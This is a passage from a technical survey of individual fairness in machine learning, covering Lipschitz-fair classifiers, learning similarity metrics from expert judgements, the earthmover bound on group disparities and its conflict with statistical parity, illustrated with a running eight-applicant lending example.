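Dwork and colleagues left open whether the exponential upper bound could be lowered towards the linear lower bound. They argue that many metrics in machine learning have a small doubling dimension, unlike the space of databases in differential privacy. A metric based on a single credit score certainly does, but one that compares people on dozens of independent traits may not. In that case, fairness would leave the vendor with stand-ins who only loosely resemble the applicant.

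### People who were not in the sample

The Fairness LP gives odds only to the people in V. A bank needs a rule for visitors it hasn't seen yet.

For yes/no decisions under total variation, a fair rule is a Lipschitz function of the person. A classical theorem by McShane and Whitney, which *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (2026) uses for a different purpose, shows that any such function can be extended from a sample to the whole space with no loss of fairness. If a person s in the sample has chance p(s) of a yes, the chance for a new person x must lie between p(s) − d(x, s) and p(s) + d(x, s). Giving every new person the highest of their lower limits produces a fair rule for everybody, and so does giving every new person the lowest of their upper limits, provided that the metric obeys the triangle inequality and the data owner cuts the results off at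 0 and 1. Every other fair extension lies between these two.

If a ninth applicant arrives with a score of 0.4, the chances already given to the other eight require this applicant's chance to be exactly 0.65. An applicant with a score of 0.9 could get any chance from 0.9 to 1, and the vendor would choose 1.

With more than two outcomes, or under the ratio measure, extending each chance separately is not enough, because the extended chances must also add up to 1. Liu and Qiu (2026) address this in location privacy in *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms*. They solve the linear program for a few seed locations and fill in the rest by interpolation, in several stages, under conditions that preserve the exact guarantee. An earlier method of this kind had already handled between 40,000 and 130,000 locations.

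An extension preserves fairness but may not be accurate. If a new person is at distance 1 from everyone in the sample, the limits allow any chance from 0 to 1, so the sample doesn't help to choose an accurate one. Almost everybody must be close to someone in the sample, which takes a lot of people when they differ in many ways. The same problem arises in *Envy-Free Classification* (2018), which uses another notion of fairness, under which nobody should prefer someone else's odds to their own. The paper gives each newcomer the odds of the nearest person in the sample, and in several natural situations an exponentially large sample is enough for this to work with high probability.

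The difficulty can be computational as well as statistical. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, Rothblum and Yona construct two metrics that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Under the first, all distances are 1, so every classifier is fair. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 for whom the correct decision is the opposite, so any perfectly fair classifier is wrong half the time. An efficient learner that must be perfectly fair under both metrics therefore can't be right much more than half the time under either, although under the first a simple rule that looks at one feature is both fair and always right. Rothblum and Yona admit that the metrics are contrived. Their result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but leaves open whether one exists for natural metrics.

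This is another reason for their relaxed condition, which lets a small share α of pairs break the limit and gives the rest a slack of γ. The sample they need grows with the inverse square of the permitted error in each of α and γ, so halving both errors takes sixteen times as many people. They also check fairness on far fewer pairs than the Fairness LP does, because each person in the sample belongs to just one pair. This makes the pairs statistically independent and leaves half as many pairs as people.

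Minimising the number of violating pairs is a hard optimisation problem, so Rothblum and Yona make their algorithm efficient by limiting the total size of the violations instead. As a result, their learner is competitive only with classifiers that meet a stricter standard. If α and γ are both 0.1, it matches the best classifier of its type whose share of violations and slack add up to 0.01. The method works for linear rules, in which the chance of a yes changes in proportion to a weighted sum of a person's features, and for S-shaped rules, which can approximate a cut-off. For S-shaped rules, the running time grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve, so sharper decisions take much longer to learn.

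Wu and colleagues noted in 2022 that, to their knowledge, all such learning guarantees for metric fairness covered only randomised classifiers. More recent theory has mostly addressed other kinds of fairness. For example, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) covers both randomised and deterministic classifiers, but only for fairness between groups.

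### Training methods since 2025

Most practical methods replace the hard constraint with a penalty for unfairness, added to the quantity a model minimises in training. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* penalises the difference between each person's predicted chance and the average among their neighbours, weighted by similarity. Its main test uses Adult, a set of 46,447 census records, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The table reports balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else) and the share of people whose prediction is more than half a percentage point from their neighbours' average.

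| Method | Balanced accuracy | People out of line with neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenSR, adversarial training | 76.65% | 50.02% |
| iFlipper, changes the training data (setting with fewest violations) | 74.78% | 54.74% |
| SenSeI, adversarial training | 71.00% | 19.41% |
| Penalty on each pair of neighbours | 73.45% | 18.04% |
| Penalty on distance from neighbours' average | 73.67% | 18.14% |

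Compared with SenSR, the two neighbour penalties cut the violations by almost two thirds but lower accuracy by about three points. Their results are nearly the same, and both do better than SenSeI. The measure of violations favours them, though, because it is almost exactly what the new method minimises.

It is also weaker than the Lipschitz condition. Someone with a 70% chance whose two equally close neighbours have 40% and 100% matches their average exactly, and a person without neighbours passes automatically. Results on a separate check of the differences between pairs of neighbours also improved as the penalty grew, which suggests that the gains are real. But about 18% of people were still out of line with their neighbours, so these methods reduce unfairness but do not rule it out.

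Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) points out that such audits depend on a tolerance that determines which pairs count as similar, and that most work leaves this tolerance unspecified or lets each method set its own.

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) aim for a formal guarantee of fairness. They start with a neural network that a verification program has proved fair. This step took between 2 and 38 minutes on their six datasets. They then train the network while randomly altering the protected attributes in the data, with odds chosen so that the updates, on average, introduce no dependence on those attributes. Starting from a proven network avoids having to prove an ordinary trained network fair, which can fail. When other researchers tried to verify 25 such networks, they proved 19 unfair and got no answer for the other 6.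 The guarantee for the trained network is slightly weaker than the one for the starting network, because it covers the expected update and limits how often an actual update strays far from it.

Zhang and Sun also use a much narrower definition, in which two people who differ only in protected attributes such as race or sex must get the same outcome. In the metric, those two people are at distance 0, and any other two people are far enough apart that the condition doesn't constrain their outcomes. The population then splits into clusters, so a deterministic network can satisfy this definition without treating everyone alike. But such a network makes no use of the protected attributes, so it has the same weakness as fairness through blindness.

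## Where does the measure of similarity come from?

The Fairness LP takes the similarity metric as an input and enforces it just as strictly when the metric is bad. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to reflect the truth about who is alike for a task or, where nobody knows the truth, the best approximation society can agree on.

### A public metric, partly learned

"Fairness through awareness" proposes a public metric, supplied by an outside body and open to revision. It also points out that many institutions already use metrics without publishing them. Lenders compare credit scores, colleges combine grades with test scores, and some admissions offices add points to the SAT scores of applicants from disadvantaged groups. A credit score is an imperfect model for such a metric, though, because it places people on a single scale and so looks like a measure of quality, whereas a metric over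 many attributes gives only the distance between two people.

Machine learning can help measure how similar two people are when they belong to the same group. Across groups, Dwork and colleagues expected to need human insight, because the same record can mean different things in different groups. They suggested building a metric on the majority first, then using expert knowledge to match each member of the minority to a member of the majority. In their example of the two cultures, a talented minority engineering student would be matched with a talented majority finance student and given that student's distances to everybody else. Computer scientists call this kind of problem *metric labeling*. One weakness is that the method uses the majority as the reference population, so it doesn't work well for someone who resembles nobody in the majority.

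Expert judgements are expensive, and nobody could collect one for every pair in a large population. Dwork and colleagues asked how many pairs experts would have to judge to estimate every distance to within a factor C of the correct one. They left the question open, but noted that it resembles the study of *spanners*, which are compact approximations of a metric, and suggested allowing large errors on a fraction of the pairs.

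Overestimating the distance between two people permits unfair treatment, while underestimating it only reduces the vendor's accuracy. If every estimate is within a factor of 2 of the true distance, the data owner can rule out overestimates by halving them all, but some may then be only a quarter of the true distance.

### What depends on the scale

A metric has to settle who is closer to whom, and also how large the distances are compared with differences in probability. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves all the comparisons between pairs unchanged, but it changes which classifiers are fair. For the eight applicants, the effect is large:

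| Distances multiplied by | Fewest expected mistakes | Applicants who face a draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.375 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the distances are doubled, the vendor can reject everyone below 0.5, accept everyone above it, and toss a coin for the two applicants with exactly 0.5. Multiplying them by 4 instead, as before, makes the plain cut-off fair. Two people who agree completely about which applicants are most alike could therefore still disagree about whether the vendor needs chance, because that depends on the scale of the distances.

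The same issue arises with legal cut-offs. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, cites work by Johnson and Jordan, who object that if a distance defines likeness, sharp limits such as a minimum driving age violate the legal maxim that like cases deserve like treatment. As with the test score of 61, a driving age of 17 is fair only if a one-day difference in age counts as maximal.

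### Learning distances from comparisons

Much of the later work gets the metric by asking people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes that a fair-minded person who knows the field, called the *arbiter*, can recognise similarity without being able to define it. Ilvento's method asks the arbiter whether a is closer to b or to c, which is fairly easy to answer. It also asks for the distance between a and b as a number, but as rarely as possible, because few people can give consistent numbers.

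It measures everybody from one reference person, r. If D is the true distance, the triangle inequality guarantees that

|D(r, x) − D(r, y)| ≤ D(x, y),

so the left-hand side can serve as a stand-in for the distance between x and y. Ilvento calls a stand-in that never overestimates a *submetric*. Any classifier that is fair under a submetric is also fair under the true metric.

To find the distances from r, the arbiter first sorts everyone by closeness to r, using only the easy comparisons, and then gives numerical distances for the first and last person in the order. If these differ by more than the chosen precision, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. For 10,000 people and a precision of 0.1, the arbiter makes about 120,000 comparisons but gives at most about 210 numerical distances.

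The choice of reference person affects how many mistakes the vendor must expect. In the constructed example, measuring from the applicant with score 0 recovers every distance exactly, and the vendor can still get down to 1.75 expected mistakes. Measuring from an applicant with score 0.5 puts those with 0.25 and 0.75 at the same distance, so the submetric treats them as identical, and it does the same to the applicants with 0 and 1. The vendor then expects at least three mistakes, which is no better than accepting everybody.

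Taking the largest distance given by any of several reference people solves this problem, because the result still never overestimates the true distance. Ilvento shows that a random set of reference people is usually enough if most people have plenty of close neighbours. If each of these people has 5% of the population close to them, about 120 reference people are enough with 95% probability. Sorting 10,000 people around each reference person would take about 15 million comparisons. Ilvento therefore has the arbiter judge only a sample, and a learning algorithm predicts how far newcomers are from each reference person. The work is purely theoretical and assumes that such predictions can be learned. The main results also require that the arbiter is always consistent and that, if there are several arbiters, they all agree.

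Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask experts no numerical questions and allow for mistakes in their answers. They assume a *Mahalanobis distance*, which is ordinary straight-line distance after reweighting and combining people's features. In their model, an expert judging whether b or c is closer to a is more likely to be right when the squared distances from a to b and from a to c differ more. If they differ by 1, the expert is right 73% of the time. They prove that under these assumptions their estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people in the data grows.

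Comparisons cannot reveal the scale directly, though, because doubling every distance would not change which of two people is closer. In this model, the scale comes from the experts' mistakes, so more consistent answers give larger estimated distances. But consistency measures how clearly experts can see a difference between two people, not how differently a lender may treat them. A regulator would still have to choose the multiplier, and for the eight applicants that choice can change the number of mistakes from none to more than two.

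### Asking about treatment instead

Another approach is to ask people how two individuals should be treated relative to each other, without using distances. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, allow four answers: A and B should be treated alike, A at least as well as B, B at least as well as A, or no constraint. Their algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the answers up to a chosen tolerance. The result is usually a random mixture of several deterministic classifiers, so each person again has some probability of each outcome.

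They tried this on records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had gathered to examine COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Each of 43 undergraduates saw 50 random pairs of defendants and decided whether the two should get the same prediction. Their decisions produced 1,432 constraints in total.

Without constraints, the classifier was wrong about 32% of the time. Jung and colleagues then enforced each student's constraints separately, with a tolerance of 0.3. Among students who had chosen about 16 constraints each, error rates differed by up to eight percentage points, so accuracy depended heavily on which pairs they had picked. When the researchers combined all 43 students into one panel, roughly a quarter of the constraints accounted for the entire loss of accuracy. The students were not people whom COMPAS affects,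 and Jung and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary.

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asks ordinary participants about pairs of individuals rather than groups because the answers depend less on mathematical ability. The algorithms in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) also use human feedback on unfair treatment, and the sense of similarity behind that feedback doesn't have to obey the triangle inequality.

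These methods don't need a metric, but they still need a tolerance, which limits how much the odds can differ between two defendants who should be treated alike. At a tolerance of 0, their odds must be identical, and at 1, the answers about who should be treated alike have no effect.

### A small sample of distances

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, train a classifier without learning the whole metric, using distances that a panel of experts gives for a random sample of pairs. The classifier must satisfy *metric multifairness*, which means that for each set of pairs in a large collection, the average difference in treatment exceeds the average distance by no more than a small slack, τ.

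Comparing only whole groups would give little protection. If one racial group has much better credit scores on average than another, the average distance between them is large. A bank could then treat everyone in the first group better than everyone in the second, even people with equally good credit. The collection should therefore include the smaller sets that a simple procedure, such as a short decision tree, can pick out.

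The number of distances the experts have to provide grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so squaring the number of sets roughly doubles the number of distances. This number does not depend on how complicated the metric is. Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. But the sets must not be too rare, because otherwise a random sample would contain too few of their pairs.

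This guarantee is weak for any one person. If the pairs in some set are 0.02 apart on average and τ is 0.03, the average difference in treatment is at most 0.05, but the difference could still be 0.2 for as many as a quarter of the pairs.

### How much difference will people accept?

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) asks people which defendants are similar and, as a separate question about scale, how large a gap between the risk scores of similar defendants is acceptable. The study also uses the COMPAS data. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of African-American defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.55 and 0.51 respectively, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

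Thirty Black and thirty white respondents then each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants with their risk scores and judged whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. The gap that a typical respondent would accept half the time was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel. The panels may not really differ, because under a stricter summary of the same answers the interval for the difference runs from −0.035 to 0.075, which includes zero.

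These limits are tight. If they applied to people's chances of a yes/no outcome, getting from someone certain of a no to someone certain of a yes would take at least 26 steps between similar people at a limit of 0.039. At 0.063, it would take at least 16. Unless the population has gaps, a random draw would have to decide the outcome for many people.

Complying with the limits reduced accuracy only slightly. A model that Shah trained with a looser limit of 0.10 violated the respondents' limits for 22% of the pairs tested and was 68.1% accurate. Training with the respondents' own limits reduced the violations to 3.4% and accuracy to 67.2%. But the metric in this test used partly different features from those the annotators had seen, including COMPAS's own scores, so these figures don't show whether the annotators would have found the results fair.

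Shah also tried moving every score towards 0.5, to a tenth of its original distance. This removed every violation, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because everyone remained on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off and got the same yes/no decision. Limits on scores therefore protect people only if the decision is drawn at random, with the score as its probability.

Shah's main results concern what happens when a standard changes, as it must if a public metric is open to revision. People's chances have to change if the current gap between any pair exceeds the new limit. The largest change for any individual can be kept to half of the largest such excess, but no less. For example, a regulator might halve all the distances between the eight applicants. The applicant with score 0 has a 0.25 chance of acceptance, and those with score 0.75 are certain to be accepted. The gap between their chances is 0.75,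 but the new limit is 0.375, so someone's chance must change by at least 0.1875. Doubling the distances would not force any change.

Preparing for several possible revisions at once can require larger changes to scores than preparing for one. In one of Shah's examples, four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Meeting either of two possible standards would require moving scores by at most 1/12, but meeting both requires a move of 1/4. With n people, the required move can be up to n − 1 times as large as when the decision-maker knows which standard will apply, so frequent or unpredictable revisions could force large changes to scores.

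### Does the metric assume what it should prove?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot be a definition of fairness, because it relies on prior judgements about what is fair. Two college applicants might have similar grades and test scores and have gone to the same school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. If the metric ignores wealth, the distance between them is only 0.01, and a classifier that gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.7 is unfair. A metric that counted wealth could permit the same scores. Someone must therefore decide that counting wealth would be unfair before the classifier can be judged unfair.

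That criticism seems right about the definition, but it matters less for the framework as a procedure. Dwork and colleagues deliberately left the moral judgement to an outside body, and a published metric makes that judgement specific enough to dispute and complaints possible to check. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should be provable from finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets this requirement, since two people, their odds and the distance between them are enough to prove a violation. An applicant who sees only their own outcome lacks that evidence, so an auditor would need access to the odds.

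Researchers have also tried to settle by experiment which features belong in the metric. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), crowdworkers judge whether it is fair that two defendants received different predictions when a similarity function rates them as highly similar. If the function is good, people should find the difference unfair, so every "fair" answer counts against it. The researchers compare a function that includes race with one that leaves out all disputed features. If the version with race does significantly worse, they conclude that race should not be in the metric. The method still relies on moral judgement, but on the participants' rather than the researchers', which may be more legitimate.

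### Bias in the people who judge

Human arbiters also have implicit biases, and Fleisher stresses that these are often systematic. The method of Olson and colleagues can average out random mistakes, but if all the experts share a prejudice, collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of a prejudiced metric. Kim and colleagues warn that credit scores may also encode past discrimination, in which case a metric built on them would require lenders to respect distances that discrimination created.

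Hiding race from the arbiters is not a clear solution, because it prevents them from correcting for discrimination as well as from acting on prejudice. Shah's profile cards left race out. Jung and colleagues included it, so a student who believed that the police target minorities could give less weight to a Black defendant's criminal record. It helps to recruit arbiters from several groups and compare their answers, as Shah did with the two panels, but the comparison can only reveal biases that the panels don't share.

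### Differences without a common measure

Fleisher's most basic objection is that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Suppose a college compares a gifted violinist with a gifted mathematician and finds neither the better applicant. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher grade should make the violinist the better applicant. But the college may still find neither better, which philosophers call *insensitivity to sweetening*. Fleisher argues that when such values matter for a task, no distance can represent how similar two people are.

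One reply is that not every pair needs a distance. The method of Jung and colleagues lets people answer that a pair should have no constraint, and under total variation a distance of 1 has the same effect. But this only works if no chain of similar people connects the violinist to the mathematician, because the limits along such a chain add up to a limit on how differently the two can be treated. It also gives little protection to applicants who are hard to compare. Fleisher recommends keeping individual fairness but using it alongside other tests of fairness.

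## When does similar treatment also give groups equal outcomes?

Dwork and colleagues rejected statistical parity (equal rates across groups) as a definition of fairness, but they also worked out when their own condition produces it.

### Why equal rates are not enough

Statistical parity neutralises redundant encodings because it constrains the resulting rates, whatever data led to them. If two groups of equal size get an outcome at exactly the same rate, knowing that someone got it gives no information about which group they belong to. Dwork and colleagues state that a small gap in rates gives almost the same protection, but this is wrong for rare outcomes. If 2% of group S and 1% of an equally large group T see an advertisement, the gap is one percentage point, yet two thirds of the people who see it come from S.

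*Fairness through awareness* objects to parity because a classifier can satisfy it and still treat individuals badly. This can happen through ignorance alone. An organisation that looks for talent only among finance students could satisfy parity by taking the same share of each group, yet miss the most talented members of the minority if they study other subjects.

A vendor can also deliberately accept unqualified members of S, then cite their poor record as a reason to reject members of S in future. Dwork and colleagues call this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. A vendor who picks members of S at random, without checking their qualifications, creates the same poor record unintentionally. Dwork and colleagues also report a milder version from hiring, in which a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but takes less care to invite the strongest ones.

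Of the eight applicants, the vendor could accept the two lowest scorers from S and the two highest from T. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 50%, which satisfies parity. But the S applicant with a score of 0.75 would be certain of rejection and the T applicant with the same score certain of acceptance, which violates the Lipschitz condition because the distance between them is 0.

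The remaining case is *subset targeting*, which works because parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets. Suppose that 5% of HIV-positive people have AIDS. An advertiser puts everyone with AIDS in one customer category, together with a random 5% of HIV-negative people. The category contains 5% of each group, so parity between HIV-positive and HIV-negative people holds. The advertiser can then refuse to deal with anybody in the category, which excludes everyone with AIDS and one in twenty of its HIV-negative customers. Dwork and colleagues left open whether the Lipschitz condition, with a suitable metric, would protect people better here.

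### The earthmover theorem

Individual fairness limits how much acceptance rates can differ between two groups, S and T. Under total variation, the largest gap a fair classifier can produce is at most the *earthmover distance* between the groups, and equals it when no two people are more than 1 apart.

The earthmover distance is the least average distance people must be moved to turn one group's distribution into the other's. Let h(x, y) be the share of the group moved from x's position to y's. Then

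d_EM(S, T) = min Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y), summed over all x and y,

where the amounts leaving each x add up to x's share of S, and the amounts arriving at each y add up to y's share of T. Many later papers call it the Wasserstein distance.

To prove the upper limit, suppose the groups are the same size, and pair each member of S with a member of T. The gap in acceptance rates is the average difference between partners' chances of acceptance. Under the Lipschitz condition, each difference is at most the distance between the partners, so the gap is at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every pairing, and the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, which is the earthmover distance. If the groups differ in size, the same argument works with fractions of people. For example, each of 100 people in S could be split into thirds, with each third matched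 to one of the 300 people in T.

Each of the four applicants from S can be paired with the applicant from T who scored 0.25 higher. The average distance within pairs is 0.25, so no fair classifier can produce a gap of more than 25 percentage points between the groups' expected acceptance rates. Under the vendor's best odds, the expected rate is 62.5% for S and 81.25% for T, a gap of 18.75 points. If each applicant's chance of acceptance equals their score, the rates are 37.5% and 62.5%, so the gap is the maximum 25 points.

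Another pairing shows where the gap comes from. Three applicants from S can each be paired with someone from T who has the same score, at distance 0. The remaining pair, an S applicant with score 0 and a T applicant with score 1, is at distance 1, so the average distance is again 0.25. As long as equal scores get equal chances, the gap is a quarter of the difference between these two people's chances, whatever chances the other six get.

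The theorem also covers more than two outcomes. If a bank offers fifty credit cards, we can divide them into those shown more often to group S and those shown more often to group T, and treat the two sets as yes and no. The difference between the groups' chances of being shown a card from one set is the total variation distance between their distributions over cards, so the same limit applies to that distance.

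Pairing people up limits more than the gap between the groups' average acceptance rates. Two groups can have the same acceptance rate even if everyone in one has a 50% chance of acceptance, while half of the other are certain to be accepted and half are certain to be rejected. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, therefore compare the groups' whole distributions of scores. They work at the lender Discover, where staff assess a model before anyone has chosen a cut-off. The earthmover distance between the distributions of scores equals the gap in acceptance rates averaged over all possible cut-offs. If the scoring rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, this distance cannot exceed the earthmover distance between the groups themselves.

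### What duality adds

Pairing proves that the gap cannot exceed the earthmover distance, but not that some fair classifier reaches it. Dwork and colleagues use linear programming duality to prove that one does. The most unequal fair classifier is the solution to a linear program that maximises the gap, subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people, where p(x) is x's chance of a yes. The dual program has a weight for each of these limits, and the best weights are the amounts h(x, y) in the plan that moves S onto T with the smallest average distance. The two programs have the same optimal value, so the largest gap equals the earthmover distance.

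This equality, unlike the upper limit, requires that distances obey the triangle inequality and that none exceeds 1. Without the triangle inequality, a chain of short distances could force two people's chances closer together than the distance between them requires. The second assumption matters because the proof ignores the rule that a chance can't be more than 1. Ignoring it is safe if the lowest chance is 0 and nobody is more than 1 away from the person who has it.

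Rescaling the distances between the eight applicants shows what goes wrong otherwise:

| Distances multiplied by | Earthmover distance | Largest gap a fair classifier can show | Gap under the vendor's best odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 12.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25 points | 18.75 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 points | 25 points |
| 4 | 1 | 25 points | 25 points |

Once the distances are doubled, the theorem's limit is 50 points but the true maximum stays at 25. Replacing every distance above 1 with 1 fixes the mismatch. This does not change which classifiers are fair, since total variation never exceeds 1, and it preserves the triangle inequality. The earthmover distance in the last two rows then drops to 0.25, which matches the true maximum. Miroshnikov and colleagues call the levelling-off of the true maximum "saturation". They also extend the equality from finite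 populations to continuous features with a bounded range, after dividing all distances by a large enough number.

At the original scale, the Lipschitz condition doesn't lower the maximum gap for the eight applicants below what treating equal scores equally already guarantees. That maximum is 25 percentage points, the total variation distance between the groups' scores. The condition helps much more when the groups' scores are close together but do not coincide. Suppose scores in S are spread uniformly over the even numbers from 0 to 98, scores in T are spread uniformly over the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and each test point counts for a distance of 0.01. A rule that accepts odd scores accepts all of T and none of S, because whether a score is odd or even is a redundant encoding of group membership. The earthmover distance is 0.01, so under the Lipschitz condition the gap can be at most one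 percentage point.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all fair classifiers. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) summarises it as saying that individual fairness implies group fairness if and only if the distance between the groups is small. That is right about what the condition guarantees, but a particular fair classifier may give the groups equal outcomes even if they are far apart. For example, it could accept everybody or, more usefully, give very little weight to the feature on which the groups differ.

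*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) treats both individual fairness and parity as stability when the population changes. A rule is individually fair if its results change little when people's features shift a little, and it satisfies parity if the overall acceptance rate stays the same when the mix of groups changes. Under the vendor's best odds, the expected acceptance rate among the eight applicants is 71.9%. It would fall towards 62.5% as the share of people like those in S grew, and rise towards 81.25% as the share like those in T grew. The earthmover distance links the two kinds of change, because replacing S with T amounts to shifting people's features by 0.25 on average.

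### Groups that the metric places far apart

If the metric puts two groups far apart, individual fairness permits large disparities. Dwork and colleagues return to the case in which something like a credit score splits the population into two distant clusters. With 1,000 people, their proportions are:

| | Lower-score cluster | Higher-score cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | 90 | 10 |
| T | 90 | 810 |

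Suppose the clusters are at distance 1 from each other and everyone within a cluster is at distance 0. To turn S's distribution into T's, 80% of S must move from one cluster to the other, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. This is the largest gap in outcomes between the groups that individual fairness allows. A bank reaches it by showing the better loan advertisement to the higher-score cluster and the worse one to the lower-score cluster. The classifier is fair to individuals, but 10% of S sees the better advertisement, compared with 90% of T.

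This may be acceptable, since people who are better able to repay get better terms. But a vendor hostile to S could replace the worse advertisement with an offensive message meant to drive customers away. It would lose 180 people, half of them from T, and keep 820, only ten of them from S. The Lipschitz condition would still hold, because everyone in the lower-score cluster would get the same treatment. Dwork and colleagues say in their introduction that their definition prevents cutting off a segment of the population in which a protected group is over-represented, but their own example shows that it doesn't always do so.

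A regulator might answer that a metric for choosing between loan offers is the wrong one for deciding whom to drive away, and that everyone should count as similar for that second decision. That seems right, but it weakens the arrangement in which the data owner applies the metric once and the vendor uses the labels however it likes, because someone would have to check what the vendor shows each cluster.

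Directly imposing parity conflicts with the Lipschitz condition. Among the eight applicants, exact parity would require the lowest and highest scorers to have the same chance, as long as the vendor treats equal scores equally. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that for deterministic scores, under mild assumptions, the most accurate adjustment that achieves parity violates the Lipschitz condition unless the original scores already had parity. The adjustment has to move different groups' scores in different directions, so two people who started with the same score end up with different ones. Xu and Strohmer exclude rules that give everyone the same score or add enough noise to hide the differences, because such rules satisfy both requirements but ignore people's qualifications.

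The two standards may be less opposed than this suggests. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict comes mostly from applying the measures bluntly, and that the choice between them should depend on the source of the unfairness in each case. If applicants from S score lower because the scores understate their ability, the distances are wrong and a gap of 25 points results from that error. If the scores are accurate for the task, the vendor may be treating individuals fairly in a society that gave them unequal chances earlier. The earthmover distance is the same in both cases, so it can show how large a disparity the metric permits but not whether that disparity is acceptable.

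### The ratio measure and an open question

The 2012 theorem is weaker under the relative ℓ∞ metric, D_∞. The similar-treatment condition is stricter than under total variation, so the largest possible gap between the groups' outcomes is still at most the earthmover distance, but it need not equal that distance. Dwork and colleagues asked for an exact characterisation of when the D_∞ condition implies parity.

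A lemma from privacy research makes the upper limit at least twice as tight. Suppose x and y have chances p and q of a yes, with p the larger, and d is the distance between them. The condition gives p ≤ e^d · q for acceptance and 1 − q ≤ e^d · (1 − p) for rejection. Hence p − q is at most (e^d − 1)q and also at most (e^d − 1)(1 − p). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

p − q ≤ (e^d − 1)/(e^d + 1) = tanh(d/2) ≤ d/2.

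*Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries* (Ding, He and Zhu, 2026) proves a more general version that allows some slack. Applying it to each pair in the pairing argument lowers the limit on the gap to half the earthmover distance.

For the eight applicants, this lowers the limit from 25 points to 12.5. Using tanh(d/2) itself, and pairing the lowest scorer with the highest and the other six with applicants who have the same score, lowers it to 11.6. The largest gap any classifier can produce under D_∞ is 9.8 points, and the vendor's best odds produce 8.9. Pairing gives a higher limit because it does not account for the applicants in between. Below 50%, the limit on the ratio of acceptance chances determines how fast the chance of acceptance can rise with the score, and above 50% the limit on the ratio of rejection chances does. Over the steps from score 0 to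 score 1, the chance can therefore rise by at most 0.39, although the distance between the two ends would allow 0.46.

For any particular finite population, a linear program still computes the largest gap exactly, but nobody appears to have published a general description of that gap in terms of moving one group onto the other. The nearest result is in *Generalized bisimulation metrics* (Chatzikokolakis, Gebler and colleagues, 2014), a paper about verifying that randomised programs protect privacy. It gives an exact dual for the largest *ratio* between two groups' average chances when the ratio between any two individuals' chances is limited. The dual is again a moving problem, except that each unit counts for e^d times as much after travelling a distance d.

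This does not settle the question, because parity concerns the difference between the groups' rates, while the program limits the ratio between them for only one of two opposite outcomes. It does address the problem of rare outcomes, though. Among the eight applicants, one group's rate can be at most e^0.25, or about 1.28, times the other's. However rare an outcome is, the probability that someone who received it came from a given group is then at most about 56%.

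## How can group parity be imposed when it does not follow?

The Lipschitz condition lets the vendor accept 62.5% of S and 81.25% of T on average. A regulator who wants equal rates has to make that a separate requirement. Parity is a linear condition on people's chances of acceptance, so the obvious first attempt is to add it to the Fairness LP and change nothing else.

### Both conditions for everybody

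Under both conditions, the applicants with scores 0 and 1 must have the same chance p of acceptance. The vendor expects p wrong acceptances from the first and 1 − p wrong rejections from the second, for a total of one mistake whatever p is. Each pairing of an applicant who scored 0.25 with one who scored 0.5 still adds at least 0.75 expected mistakes. The vendor must therefore expect at least 2.5 mistakes, compared with 1.75 without parity and 3 if it accepts everyone.

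One rule that reaches 2.5 gives the scores from 0 to 1, in ascending order, chances of 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 0.75. Both groups then have a rate of 75%. But the weakest applicant has a better chance than the two who scored 0.25, and the strongest has a worse chance than the two who scored 0.75. Other rules do equally well, but they all give some weaker applicant a better chance than a stronger one. A rule that never did this would have to give everybody the same chance, because the lowest and highest scorers share a chance.

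Dwork and colleagues call this effect a collapse. Their population has two distant clusters, and the lower-score cluster holds 90% of S and 10% of T. Let q be the chance that someone in the lower cluster sees the better loan advertisement, and r the chance for someone in the upper cluster. Parity requires 0.9q + 0.1r = 0.1q + 0.9r, which holds only if q = r. The bank would have to show everyone the same mix of advertisements and ignore what it knows about them.

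### Fair affirmative action

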